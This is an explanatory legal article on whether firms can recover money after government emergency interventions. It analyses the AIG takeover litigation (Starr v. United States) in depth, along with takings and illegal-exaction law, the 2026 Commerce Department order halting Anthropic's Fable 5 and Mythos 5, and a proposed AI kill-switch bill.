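# Compensation for firms halted or taken over in an emergency: the AIG litigation, takings law and AI shutdown orders

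## How can a firm seek money after an emergency intervention?

In an emergency, a government may take over a private firm, seize its property, or order it to stop what it is doing. Under American law, whether the government must then pay the firm or its owners depends mostly on what officials did and whether they had legal authority to do it.

Emergency interventions can be as different as taking a stake in a firm and restricting who may use its products. In September 2008, the insurer American International Group (AIG) faced bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, agreed to lend it $85 billion and demanded 79.9% of its equity as part of the price. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, later sued the United States for about $40 billion, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment on the trial judgment, *Starr International Co. v.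 United States*. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers to comply.

AIG stayed in business, but its shareholders were left with a small part of it. Anthropic's owners kept their shares, and the company kept its computers and models, but it temporarily lost permission to offer two products.

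### Ownership, seizure and prohibition

Lawyers classify emergency interventions by what the government does to the property. The government can acquire ownership, as it did with AIG's equity, seize or destroy particular assets, or leave the property with its owner and forbid an activity.

Courts are most willing to order payment when the government ends up holding the property. In 1871 the Supreme Court confined compensation to such cases, holding that the Constitution required payment for a "direct appropriation" but not for "consequential injuries" from a lawful use of power. Over the twentieth century the justices came to accept that a restriction on use can sometimes amount to a taking, a history set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). Courts still treat appropriations and restrictions on use differently. In 1982 the Court found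 a taking where a law made landlords accept cable television equipment that filled about one and a half cubic feet on each building and cost them almost nothing. Yet a prohibition that costs a business a large sum may not be a taking, because almost every regulation costs somebody money and courts will not make the government compensate everyone it regulates. Destruction is harder to classify because officials who destroy property to stop a danger gain no asset by it. Takings in response to an emergency can go uncompensated, as the legal writer Micah Musser notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026).

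Applying this sorting to an AI company requires a few technical terms. A developer produces a model in a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips in which software repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, to make the model perform better. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, states that the weights and the model's architecture (its design) together make up the entire working model. Deployment means offering a trained model to users. Users of a model like Fable 5 send prompts over the internet and get back answers, but never see the weights.

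The government would take ownership of an AI developer by acquiring its shares. It would seize assets by taking the weights or impounding the chips. It would forbid an activity by issuing a halt order, meaning an order to stop or suspend something such as a training run or a deployment. The June 2026 directive worked as a halt order on deployment. The following month, two members of Congress proposed a halt power in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Both examples involve forbidding an activity, the kind of intervention for which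 owners find it hardest to recover money.

### What the Constitution promises

The Fifth Amendment ends, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation" (National Constitution Center, *Fifth Amendment*).

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property as long as it pays. The Supreme Court read the clause as implying this in *Kohl v. United States* (1875). A firm that relies on the clause is therefore claiming payment for its property, and it need not show that officials did anything wrong.

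Each phrase has its own case law. "Private property" includes more than land: shares can qualify, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets do too. This matters to AI developers because, as Musser explains, trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for their work. Model weights are produced by a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. It is less clear whether patents qualify. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, but the *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Starr International Co. v. United States* interprets a 2015 Supreme Court decision as extending the duty to pay to patent holders.

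The government rarely has trouble meeting the "public use" requirement. Courts defer heavily to legislatures on what counts as public use, and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) five justices accepted even the transfer of land to a private party under a city's economic development plan. An order meant to avert a public danger would very likely meet the requirement.

"Just compensation" normally means the property's market value at the time of the taking. Courts measure what the owner lost, not what the government gained, which matters greatly when the firm was close to collapse anyway. A halted firm and the government would fight hardest over whether the firm's property was "taken".

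In an ordinary condemnation, say for a highway, the government goes to court first and by doing so essentially admits that it owes something. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes this from inverse condemnation, in which the owner sues, claiming that the government has already taken the property without paying. After an emergency, a firm will nearly always have to bring an inverse condemnation case and prove it, because officials have already acted and deny that any payment is due.

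### Four routes to money

Because the federal government has sovereign immunity, nobody can sue it for money unless Congress has consented. For most large claims, Congress consented in the Tucker Act, whose central provision is titled *Claims against United States generally; actions involving Tennessee Valley Authority* in the U.S. Code. It covers claims founded on the Constitution, an Act of Congress, a regulation, or an express or implied contract with the United States, along with other claims for damages "in cases not sounding in tort". A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass. The Act allows a claimant to sue but does not create a right to payment, which the claimant must find elsewhere.

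A firm can seek money under the compensation clause by bringing a takings claim. It accepts, at least for that claim, that officials had the power to do what they did, and argues that the public should bear the cost.

An illegal exaction claim rests on the opposite premise, that the government had no authority to take the money or property. It is based on the clause just before the compensation clause, which says that no person shall "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The standard definition, which the trial court used in the AIG case, covers money taken from the claimant "in contravention of the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation". If the claim succeeds, the government must return what it took, rather than pay compensation as it would for a lawful taking. An act cannot be both authorised and unauthorised, so a claimant who is unsure which it was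 pleads the two theories as alternatives, as Starr did. Most illegal exaction cases involve payments to the government. A halt order gives the government no money, so even an unlawful one is a poor fit for this type of claim.

A firm has a contract claim only if the government has broken a contractual promise to it. LSU Law Center's *The Tucker Act* lists contract cases, takings claims and tax refunds as the three main kinds of case in the court that hears Tucker Act claims. An AI developer that supplies models to a federal agency can sue if the agency breaks the agreement, but the statute that governs procurement disputes requires the agency's contracting officer to issue a decision first. But a contract with one agency does not usually promise that another agency will leave the firm's commercial products alone. A developer with no government contract has no contract claim, however much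 a shutdown order harms it.

The remaining option is a tort claim, which alleges that officials harmed the firm by acting carelessly or wrongfully. The Tucker Act excludes such claims, but the Federal Tort Claims Act allows many of them in the ordinary federal trial courts and makes the government liable roughly as a private employer would be for the negligence of its staff. However, the Federal Tort Claims Act has a large exception for the exercise of a "discretionary function", which applies even if the official abused the discretion. The exception is meant to keep judges from second-guessing policy choices through damages suits.

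An official who must decide, on incomplete evidence, whether a model is dangerous enough to withdraw relies almost entirely on this kind of discretion, whereas a postal driver who runs a red light exercises none. Even if the official weighs public safety against commercial harm badly, the firm cannot recover in tort. Its main chance of recovering is to show that a statute or regulation prescribed exactly what the official had to do and that she did something different. Emergency powers are seldom that specific, because lawmakers deliberately write them broadly.

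Congress could also create a right to payment by statute. If a law authorising halt orders required the government to compensate the developer, a claim under it would be "founded upon" an Act of Congress, so the Tucker Act would cover it. A firm with no legal right to payment can ask Congress for a private bill. Either house may refer the bill to the chief judge of the Court of Federal Claims for a report, but Congress then makes a political decision about whether to pay.

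### Where the claim goes

The Court of Federal Claims is the trial court for nearly all large Tucker Act cases, though federal district courts can also hear small ones. Appeals go only to the Federal Circuit. AIG's shareholders took this path, and a halted AI developer seeking money from the federal government under the Constitution would too.

The court mainly awards money and generally cannot tell an agency to withdraw a halt order, which shapes the whole strategy of such a case. It can add a few incidental orders to a money judgment, such as restoring someone to a government post or correcting a record. It can also issue injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it, in disputes over federal procurement.

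### Suing for money and suing to lift the order

A firm that wants its product back on the market has to ask a district court to set the order aside. In that suit the firm argues that the order was unlawful, whereas in a takings claim it accepts that the order was lawful. If the firm wins, it still gets no payment for the time its product was off the market.

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that was a customer, filed such a suit within two weeks of the June 2026 directive. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Challenges to federal agencies normally run through the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. But Congress exempted most export-control functions from the Act's judicial-review sections,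 in a U.S. Code provision headed *Administrative procedure*. Anyone challenging an export-control order like this one must therefore rely on narrower arguments, chiefly that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Legion's complaint made at least one such argument, that the models and their outputs are informational materials which the government may not restrict in this way.

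Firms sometimes try to use the compensation clause to block a measure. In December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any secret, and by June the case was on appeal. On Musser's reading, two older cases suggest that the tactic can work when the owner has no way to get paid. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco-formula law that had no mechanism for compensation, while in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court approved a federal pesticide scheme that sent companies to arbitration over the value of their data. The Tucker Act usually gives owners a way to get paid by the federal government,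 so the lack of payment is a weak reason for a judge to block a federal halt order.

Suits to block an order and suits for money differ in timing as much as in legal theory. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. An injunction in July would have had nothing left to stop, and Anthropic could recover any revenue it lost in those eighteen days from the government only through a claim for money. Such claims are slow. Starr filed its suit in November 2011, three years after the AIG rescue, and the trial court did not rule until 2015.

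## What did the courts decide about the AIG takeover?

The courts in the AIG case never made a binding ruling on whether the Federal Reserve could demand a company's shares in exchange for a loan. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that it could not, but awarded the shareholders no money. In 2017 the Federal Circuit vacated that ruling without deciding whether it was right, because the claim belonged to AIG, which had declined to bring it.

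### Eleven days in September 2008

AIG's insurance subsidiaries were profitable that summer. Its trouble came largely from a financial division that had sold credit default swaps on large amounts of mortgage debt. These contracts pay out if a debt goes bad. As mortgage investments lost value, the buyers could demand cash as security. AIG had also lent securities in exchange for cash that the borrowers could ask for back within days, and had put most of that cash into risky mortgage investments with an average life of about five years.

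On Friday, September 12, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the company urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend the estimate rose to $45 billion and then to more than $75 billion, according to the appeal opinions by Prost and Wallach (2017) in *Starr International Company v. United States*.

Officials first looked for private money, asking Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan to put together a group of lenders. The effort failed, mainly because AIG seemed to need tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth. Early on Monday the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and firms that traded with AIG began withholding payments from it.

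On Tuesday, September 16, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors approved the $85 billion loan, at 12 percent interest plus fees. Officials set the equity stake at 79.9% to stay below 80%, because above that level accounting rules would probably have forced the New York Fed to put AIG's assets and debts on its own books. Judge Thomas Wheeler (2015) recounted what happened next in *Starr International Company v. United States*. Geithner phoned Willumstad in the afternoon, gave him about two hours to get the directors' approval, and told him that he would lose his job. The directors met at about five o'clock, took advice from three law firms on whether to borrow or file for bankruptcy, and voted eleven to one for the loan. Willumstad then signed a signature page with no agreement or other document attached. AIG faxed the page at 8:44 p.m., and the final list of terms went out seven minutes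 later. The New York Fed began advancing money at once. Edward Liddy, a retired insurance executive whom the Treasury had picked within hours, took over as chief executive on September 18.

The equity terms then changed. The Board of Governors had approved warrants, which are options to buy shares at a set price and carry no vote until the holder uses them. The final term sheet left the form of the equity "to be determined". On Sunday, September 21, the New York Fed proposed preferred stock instead, which would carry 79.9% of the votes as soon as AIG issued it and could later become common stock. By Wheeler's figures, using the warrants would have cost the government about $30 billion. The credit agreement of September 22 stated the price of the preferred stock as $500,000 plus the commitment to lend.

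AIG's directors approved the agreement on the Sunday night, after some of them complained that they could not negotiate. Neither the Board of Governors nor AIG's shareholders ever voted on the new terms. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had written in a September 17 email that avoiding a shareholder vote the government did not control was "a primary goal".

### The lawsuit

Starr's chairman and controlling shareholder, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. Starr sued for itself and for two classes of AIG shareholders: those who held common stock between September 16 and 22, 2008, and those who held it on June 30, 2009, when AIG carried out a reverse stock split. Altogether 274,991 shareholders joined.

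The trial took 37 days in the autumn of 2014. Wheeler heard 36 witnesses, including Geithner, former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Starr's damages expert reached the $40 billion claim by valuing the equity stake at $35.4 billion and the losses from the stock split at about $4.7 billion.

Starr also sued the New York Fed in a federal court in Manhattan, alleging that it had breached duties owed to AIG's shareholders under company law. That suit failed in 2012 and again on appeal in 2014, so only the claim against the United States went to trial.

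### Could the Federal Reserve demand shares?

The Federal Reserve made the loan under section 13(3), which Congress added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. As it stood in 2008, the section allowed the Board of Governors, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", to authorise a loan to almost any person or business that could not borrow elsewhere. At least five governors had to vote for the loan, and the borrower had to secure it to the lending bank's satisfaction. The Federal Reserve made 123 such loans between 1932 and 1936, including $300,000 to a typewriter company and $25,000 to a firm that pledged brandy and rum, and then made no more until 2008.

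Wheeler read the power narrowly. Congress had specified interest as the lender's compensation, at a rate set "with a view of accommodating commerce and business", and had not mentioned shares. The government argued that another part of the Act gives the reserve banks "such incidental powers as shall be necessary" for the business of banking, and that the equity compensated it for the risk of lending to AIG. Wheeler relied on Supreme Court decisions from the 1920s, under which an incidental power may help carry out a power that Congress has granted but may not add a new one. He considered owning a company different from lending to it, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, whereas the government would keep its stake after AIG repaid the loan. He also found no statute that let a reserve bank replace a borrower's chief executive and run its business.

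Past practice supported the same conclusion. The Federal Reserve had never before taken equity under section 13(3), and it took none from the other firms it helped in 2008. One of them, Morgan Stanley, had borrowed more than AIG by the end of September, at 3 percent or less.

Wheeler also had documents suggesting that officials doubted their authority. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote on September 17 that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". Officials later placed the preferred stock in a trust for the Treasury's benefit because they doubted that either the Treasury or the New York Fed could hold it directly. But some of the evidence was weaker than Wheeler thought. He cited draft memoranda as the views of Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's general counsel. On appeal, Judge Evan Wallach pointed out that subordinates had written them and that Alvarez had struck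 out the passage on equity. The trust is better evidence that officials doubted their authority, but their doubt doesn't prove that they lacked it.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment on the judgment, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, criticises Wheeler's reading for making the incidental powers clause redundant, since it limits those powers to what Congress has expressly granted elsewhere. Several federal appeals courts, including one in Starr's own case against the New York Fed, have interpreted nearly identical words in the National Bank Act to cover whatever is "convenient or useful" in exercising an express power. Section 13(3) also made loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" the governors prescribed, which suggests that they could set terms other than an interest rate. The comment also faults Wheeler for restricting the Federal Reserve without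 considering how that might hamper it in a later crisis.

The comment's reading of incidental powers fits the text better, since Wheeler's gives those powers almost no effect. But even the broader test requires a connection with lending. A share of a risky borrower's future profits is a plausible price for a loan, but voting control that outlasts the debt is harder to explain that way. The comment suggests that the New York Fed may reasonably have wanted control to ensure repayment, given AIG's record of poor risk management.

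### Did AIG agree to the terms?

The government also argued that AIG had accepted the deal voluntarily. The directors had no ties to the government, they had expert advice, and all but one judged the loan better than bankruptcy. An expert witness for the government testified that the directors' incentives matched those of the shareholders. Some courts have been reluctant to find duress in such cases. The Manhattan judge who dismissed Starr's other suit wrote, "Even a choice between a rock and a hard place is still a choice." In 1987 a federal judge in Illinois held that the threat of bankruptcy is not enough to show economic duress.

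Wheeler accepted that the directors had acted rationally, but he found that AIG had no bargaining power because the Federal Reserve was the only lender left and would not discuss the main terms. The New York Fed's general counsel had described the offer as "take it or leave it". Wheeler noted that courts disagree about whether a board in that position has a real choice, and cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision about a company that had to submit to an unlawful charge or close down.

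He held that voluntary acceptance is no defence to an illegal exaction claim, so his ruling did not depend on that disagreement. If officials have no power to demand something, the other side cannot give them that power by agreeing. In a 1960 case, a shipping company needed a federal agency's permission to sell two ships to a foreign buyer. The agency granted permission on condition that the company pay $20,000, and the company agreed, paid and then sued. The government argued that an agency free to refuse permission could attach any condition it liked. The court disagreed, because the payment had nothing to do with what the agency was supposed to decide.

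Consent is a more serious obstacle to a takings claim, which assumes that the officials had the power to act. An owner who lawfully agrees to give property to the government has no takings claim unless the pressure to agree was great enough to make the consent invalid. Wheeler did not have to decide whether AIG's consent was valid, because his finding that the equity demand was unauthorised ended the takings claim. A firm that gives in to official pressure in an emergency therefore cannot cite Starr to show that its consent was invalid. An AI developer that withdrew a model at an official's informal request, before any order, would face the same difficulty.

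### The reverse stock split

The second class of shareholders complained about how the government turned its preferred stock into common stock that it could sell. AIG's charter allowed five billion common shares, and investors already held about three billion, so the company could issue only about two billion more. The government's stake would have required roughly twelve billion.

Raising the limit required a separate vote of the common shareholders, in which the government's preferred stock did not count. Some investors had sued in Delaware in November 2008 to protect that vote, and AIG conceded that they were entitled to it. At the annual meeting on June 30, 2009, a proposal to raise the limit to 9.225 billion shares failed, but the shareholders approved a reverse stock split. The split combined every twenty shares into one and left the limit at five billion. The number of shares in investors'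 hands fell to about 150 million, which left ample room under the limit to issue new shares. In 2011 the government exchanged the preferred stock for about 563 million common shares.

Starr argued that officials had designed the split to get around the vote. It pointed out that the split applied only to existing shares, that the ratio was higher than AIG needed, and that the vote came on the last possible day. But AIG's chief financial officer testified that he had suggested the split to keep the shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. They had at times closed below $1, and the exchange was going to remove stocks that failed its $1 minimum after June 30. Starr itself voted for the split, as did the holders of 85 percent of the common shares voted. The earliest evidence Wheeler found of a plan to swap preferred for common stock came from 2010.

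Wheeler rejected the claim for lack of evidence, and the Federal Circuit upheld his decision. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. Chief Judge Sharon Prost, who wrote for the court, found no such error, although she acknowledged that a different judge might have drawn another conclusion from the same evidence. More than a year had passed between the split and the exchange, which made a scheme less likely.

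### Whose claim was it?

The claim over the original equity stake failed on appeal because of a rule of company law. A shareholder can bring a direct claim for its own injury. If the company was injured, the claim belongs to the company, and a shareholder who brings it on the company's behalf is making a derivative claim. To distinguish the two, courts in Delaware, where AIG is incorporated, ask who suffered the harm and who would receive the money.

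Starr had originally made both kinds of claim. Before bringing a derivative claim, a shareholder must normally ask the directors to sue, and courts respect a refusal unless it was wrongful. AIG's board refused in January 2013, a month after the Treasury sold its last AIG shares. Wheeler dismissed the derivative claims that June because Starr had given him too little reason to doubt that the directors had used ordinary business judgment. Starr did not appeal the dismissal, so its case over the equity stake now rested entirely on the direct claims.

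Prost held that the shareholders had no direct claim. The government received new shares that AIG had created, not shares taken from Starr. Starr argued that AIG received too little for them or had no lawful reason to issue them. Either way, AIG suffered the loss, and each old share fell in value only because it was a fraction of the company. Any compensation would therefore go to AIG.

Starr replied that the government might as well have seized four out of every five shares directly from their owners. An investor who held 10 percent of AIG would indeed have ended up with about 2 percent either way. But Prost thought the difference mattered because the government deals with each owner individually when it seizes existing shares, whereas a new issue dilutes all owners equally through the company. On this reasoning, a government that makes a company issue new stock is safer from shareholder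 suits than one that confiscates existing stock, even if shareholders lose just as much.

Delaware law then had an exception for controlling shareholders who make a company issue them shares too cheaply, and Wheeler had relied on it in 2012 to let the case proceed. Prost was willing to assume that the government had overwhelming leverage over AIG from September 16. But leverage does not give a lender the duty of loyalty that a controlling shareholder owes the other shareholders. The government would have had the required control only if it had owed AIG's shareholders that duty or had directed AIG's affairs in practice.

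Prost's reasoning is least developed on the second possibility. By Wheeler's account, officials had chosen AIG's new chief executive before the directors met on September 16, and the next day the head of the New York Fed's team told senior managers that they were going to cooperate. Both events preceded the credit agreement. Prost concluded that Starr had not sufficiently shown that the government directed the company's conduct, but she said little about this evidence. A future claimant would have an even weaker case, because the Delaware Supreme Court abolished the exception in 2021, in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson*.

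Starr's other arguments also failed. It claimed that the switch from warrants to preferred stock had cost shareholders a vote, but it had never sought separate relief on that ground. It argued that the Fifth Amendment itself gave shareholders a direct claim, but Prost found no authority that the government owed its duty to them rather than to the company. Starr also argued that officials had meant to punish shareholders. Paulson had testified that the equity term did punish them, though not vindictively, since shareholders bear the losses when companies fail. Prost saw no reason why the officials' motives should determine who owned the claim.

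Under these rules, an AI developer whose model the government ordered off the market could still bring its own claim, but its investors would generally have to rely on the directors to bring it. Directors may well hesitate to sue a government that regulates the company or buys from it.

### Judge Wallach's separate opinion

Wallach agreed that the case should end but thought the court should have begun with jurisdiction. A Tucker Act claim needs a right to payment, which the compensation clause supplies but, in his view, the due process clause does not. He would therefore have required Starr to find such a right in section 13(3), which empowers the Federal Reserve to lend and does not mention paying borrowers. Wheeler had inferred a right to payment, partly because the government could otherwise nationalise a company without fear of a claim. Wallach replied that this was an argument about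 what the law should be. He complained that the trial court had put off the jurisdictional question through five years of expensive litigation.

Wallach also thought the equity demand was lawful. The Act allowed loans "otherwise secured to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank, and he considered shares a common form of security. He cited a banking regulation that lets national banks accept warrants or a share of a borrower's profits as payment for a loan. But the regulation allows warrants only if the bank does not exercise them, and AIG gave the government voting stock. Wallach also described the stake as collateral but did not answer Wheeler's point that the government would keep it after AIG had repaid the loan.

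If the demand was lawful, the case belonged under the compensation clause, and Wallach accepted that shares and voting rights are property under Delaware law. He would still have dismissed the takings claim because, in his view, Starr had not shown the particular injury of its own that the Constitution requires, since its loss came through AIG and fell on all shareholders alike. Prost answered in a footnote that it would be odd to say that diluting a shareholder's stake does not injure that shareholder. Wallach wrote only for himself, so his views on jurisdiction and on the Federal Reserve's powers are not binding.

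### What authority does the 2015 ruling keep?

On March 26, 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal. That left the Federal Circuit's judgment in place, but it was not a ruling on whether the judgment was correct.

| Question | Trial court | Federal Circuit, 2017 | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the equity demand an illegal exaction? | Yes (2015) | Vacated, with no ruling on the merits | Open |
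| Was it a taking? | No ruling | No ruling | Open |
| Could shareholders sue directly over it? | Yes (2012) | No | Settled against them |
| Could Starr sue on AIG's behalf? | No (2013) | Starr did not appeal | Settled against Starr |
| Did the stock split entitle shareholders to relief? | No (2015) | Affirmed | Settled against them |

Vacating a ruling cancels its legal effect. Wheeler's ruling on the equity claim therefore has no force as precedent, including both his conclusion that the Federal Reserve broke the law and his reasoning for awarding nothing. Lawyers can still quote his arguments for their quality, as they might quote a law review article. Even if the ruling had not been vacated, it would not have bound the other judges of the Court of Federal Claims.

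His findings of fact have a similar status. Prost relied only on facts that the parties did not seriously dispute and declined to endorse the rest of his findings. But she left in place his finding that the government had no binding right to the equity until September 22. The testimony and emails are still useful as history.

The Federal Circuit's decision in Starr is therefore a precedent about who may sue, and it does not establish whether the AIG takeover was legal. Congress also amended section 13(3) in 2010, so even a court that agreed with Wheeler would be interpreting a different text in a new case.

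### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders

Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were also rescued that month, have done better, though with a different kind of claim. The two companies buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of both by putting them into conservatorship. The Treasury promised them money in return for preferred stock and warrants for 79.9% of their common stock. In August 2012 the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that each company would pay the Treasury nearly all of its net worth above a small reserve every quarter, which left almost nothing for the other shareholders.

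Many shareholders sued for a taking or an illegal exaction. In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled against them. As in *Starr*, a central problem was that claims the shareholders had presented as their own belonged in substance to the companies. These shareholders were in one respect worse off than AIG's. AIG's board could have chosen to sue, but the statute governing the conservatorships had transferred the companies' rights to the agency, which had itself agreed to the new terms.

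The contract claim avoided this problem because the contractual terms of shares include an implied promise of good faith, which a company owes directly to its shareholders. In August 2023 a federal jury in Washington found that the 2012 change had broken that promise and awarded $612.4 million. The verdict was against the two companies and the agency as their conservator, and the Treasury was not liable. The trial judge, Royce Lamberth, refused to set the verdict aside in March 2025, and the defendants appealed.

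## Why did the shareholders win at trial and receive nothing?

The shareholders received nothing in 2015 because Judge Wheeler compared their position with what it would have been if the government had never lent to AIG. AIG would then have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so owning a fifth of a rescued company left them better off. If he had kept the loan in the comparison and removed only the unlawful demand for equity, the award could have been tens of billions of dollars.

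The baseline for this comparison is the situation that would have existed without the act the claimant is challenging. Starr and the government disagreed far more about the baseline than about arithmetic. Prost noted on appeal that they still "fervently" disputed what the shares would have been worth without the dilution, and she left the question undecided.

### Loss, not gain

In 1910, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes stated the question that determines compensation: "What has the owner lost? not, What has the taker gained?" In a 1949 case about a laundry that the army had taken over, the Supreme Court said that the taker's gain may be unrelated to the owner's loss. This rule often helps owners. If the army had run the laundry badly and gained nothing, the owner could still have claimed the value of the laundry's use.

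The same rule can reduce compensation to zero. Washington State made lawyers pool small client deposits and used the interest to pay for legal services for the poor. Without the pooling, the deposits would have earned their owners no net interest. The Supreme Court held in 2003, in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington*, that these owners had lost nothing, so the state owed them nothing. Wheeler cited *Brown* in asking what Starr's property would have been worth if the government had done nothing.

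But those precedents concerned takings, and Starr had won on illegal exaction, where the usual remedy is to give back what the government took. The government had sold all its AIG shares by the time of the trial and could not return them, so Starr asked for their value in money. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Starr International Co. v. United States* finds it reasonable that Wheeler borrowed the takings measure. Exaction cases usually involve cash, so there were few precedents on how to value property that the government can no longer give back.

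### What the experts said the shares were worth

Starr's damages expert, S.P. Kothari, started from AIG's closing price of $3.31 on September 24, 2008, the first trading day on which investors knew all the material terms of the loan. He multiplied the price by 14.69 billion shares, including the government's stake, and got $48.6 billion. The government's 79.9% came to $38.9 billion. After a deduction for certain other securities, he got $35.4 billion, or $13.16 for each existing share.

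The claim assumed that, with the same loan and no equity term, a share would have been worth about $16.47, including the $3.31 that shareholders still had. On the morning of September 16, before the rescue, AIG's shares opened at $1.85 and quickly fell to $1.25, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018).

Accountants had valued the stake lower, using much the same method with share prices from September 16. Deloitte, the New York Fed's auditor, put it at $24.5 billion, and AIG and its consultant KPMG at $23 billion. Even these figures would have meant an enormous award, but Wheeler awarded nothing because he thought the $85 billion loan had propped up the share price. He relied on another 1949 Supreme Court decision, under which the government should not in fairness have to pay for value it created.

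Two financial economists criticised Kothari's figures on the government's behalf. Anthony Saunders pointed out that AIG's share price had never come near the value that Kothari said the shareholders had lost. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because after the rescue the price already reflected the government's claim to most of the company. David Mordecai argued that dilution is not the same as economic loss, and that the rescue had raised AIG's share price. A shareholder with a smaller fraction of a more valuable company may well be richer.

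Mordecai also found that shareholders typically recovered nothing in large American bankruptcies. Compass Lexecon (2015), the consulting firm that supported his work, stressed that Wheeler cited this study prominently. The study alone could not establish what would have happened in an AIG bankruptcy, but Wheeler also had evidence about AIG itself. Insurance regulators would have seized AIG's subsidiaries, which were its main assets, to protect policyholders. Marshall Huebner, one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers, compared the order of payment to a tower of champagne glasses in which the secured creditors' glasses fill first and nothing would have reached the shareholders at the bottom.

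Huebner had worked for the lender, so his view was not independent. Starr's expert Michael Cragg blamed AIG's shortage of cash on the same panic that hit every large financial firm. If he was right, AIG's assets might have been worth more than its debts after an orderly sale. But a bankruptcy during that panic would hardly have been orderly. Even with the loan, AIG needed more time to repay. Its strategy chief, Brian Schreiber, testified that extending the loan from two years to five had avoided a hurried sale of its businesses. The evidence was therefore strong that shareholders would have recovered little or nothing in bankruptcy, but it is less clear whether bankruptcy was the right comparison.

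### Two baselines, two answers

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that a failing company's shares would have the following values:

| Situation | Value of the existing shares |
|---|---:|
| No rescue | 0 |
| Rescue on lawful terms | 100 |
| Rescue as imposed, with an unlawful term | 20 |

If a court removes only the unlawful term, the shareholders should have had 100 and have 20, so they have lost 80. If it removes the whole rescue, they should have had nothing and have 20, so they have lost nothing. Both calculations follow the rule that compensation measures the owner's loss. (The second helps the government only because the company was failing, whereas officials who halt a profitable AI model interrupt a business that would otherwise have continued.)

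The figure of 100 also depends on the assumption that the government would have made the same loan on otherwise identical terms if it had been barred from taking shares. It might have charged more interest instead. If that left the shares worth 60, the loss would be 40.

The government might also have refused to lend. Let *p* be the chance that officials would have made the lawful loan, which was worth 100 to the shareholders, and assume that otherwise there would have been no rescue. The shares would then have had an expected value of 100*p*, and the shareholders' expected loss would be 100*p* − 20. If *p* is one half, the expected loss is 30, and it is positive whenever *p* is above one fifth. Wheeler instead asked what would have happened without the government's intervention, which in effect sets *p* at zero.

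### Which baseline is better justified?

The government's case began with the fact that nobody owed AIG a loan. A slide in the United States' *Defendant's Opening Statement* (2014) read "No Entitlement to Loan". In closing, the government's lawyer told Wheeler that if the Federal Reserve had wanted to harm AIG, it could have done nothing. On this view, Starr was trying to keep the benefit of the deal while cancelling its price.

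The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) explained in a brief on appeal why it treated the equity as part of that price. AIG was mainly an insurer, and the Federal Reserve had never supervised it or limited its risks as it did with banks. The loan was the largest of its kind, and officials worried that rescuing shareholders too generously would encourage other firms to take risks in the hope of being rescued. As the Department of Justice pointed out, the private banks that tried to arrange a $75 billion loan had also asked for 79.9% of the company. They then decided that lending was too risky even on those terms. If they had gone ahead, the shareholders would still have kept only about a fifth of AIG.

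Starr could answer that the government did decide to lend, and that the law then limited what it could ask for. Wheeler had accepted this reasoning when he ruled that he had jurisdiction. He wrote that the Federal Reserve was free to refuse AIG a loan, but that its discretion ended once it decided to make one. But when he decided damages, he let the government rely on its freedom to refuse.

The officials' own view of the crisis also makes it unlikely that they would have refused to lend if their lawyers had told them on September 16 that they could charge interest but could not take shares. They lent because they believed that an AIG bankruptcy would have "catastrophic consequences" for the economy. Geithner did testify that the government would have offered no further help if AIG had rejected the terms, but he was not describing what officials would have done if the law had barred them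 from asking for equity.

The 1960 shipping case is also hard to reconcile with Wheeler's baseline. The company evidently preferred paying $20,000 to losing the sale of its ships, so comparing its position with what it would have been without permission to sell would have shown no loss. Yet the court ruled against the agency. If the government can always defend an unlawful charge by pointing to the benefit that came with it, a claimant who paid willingly will rarely recover the money.

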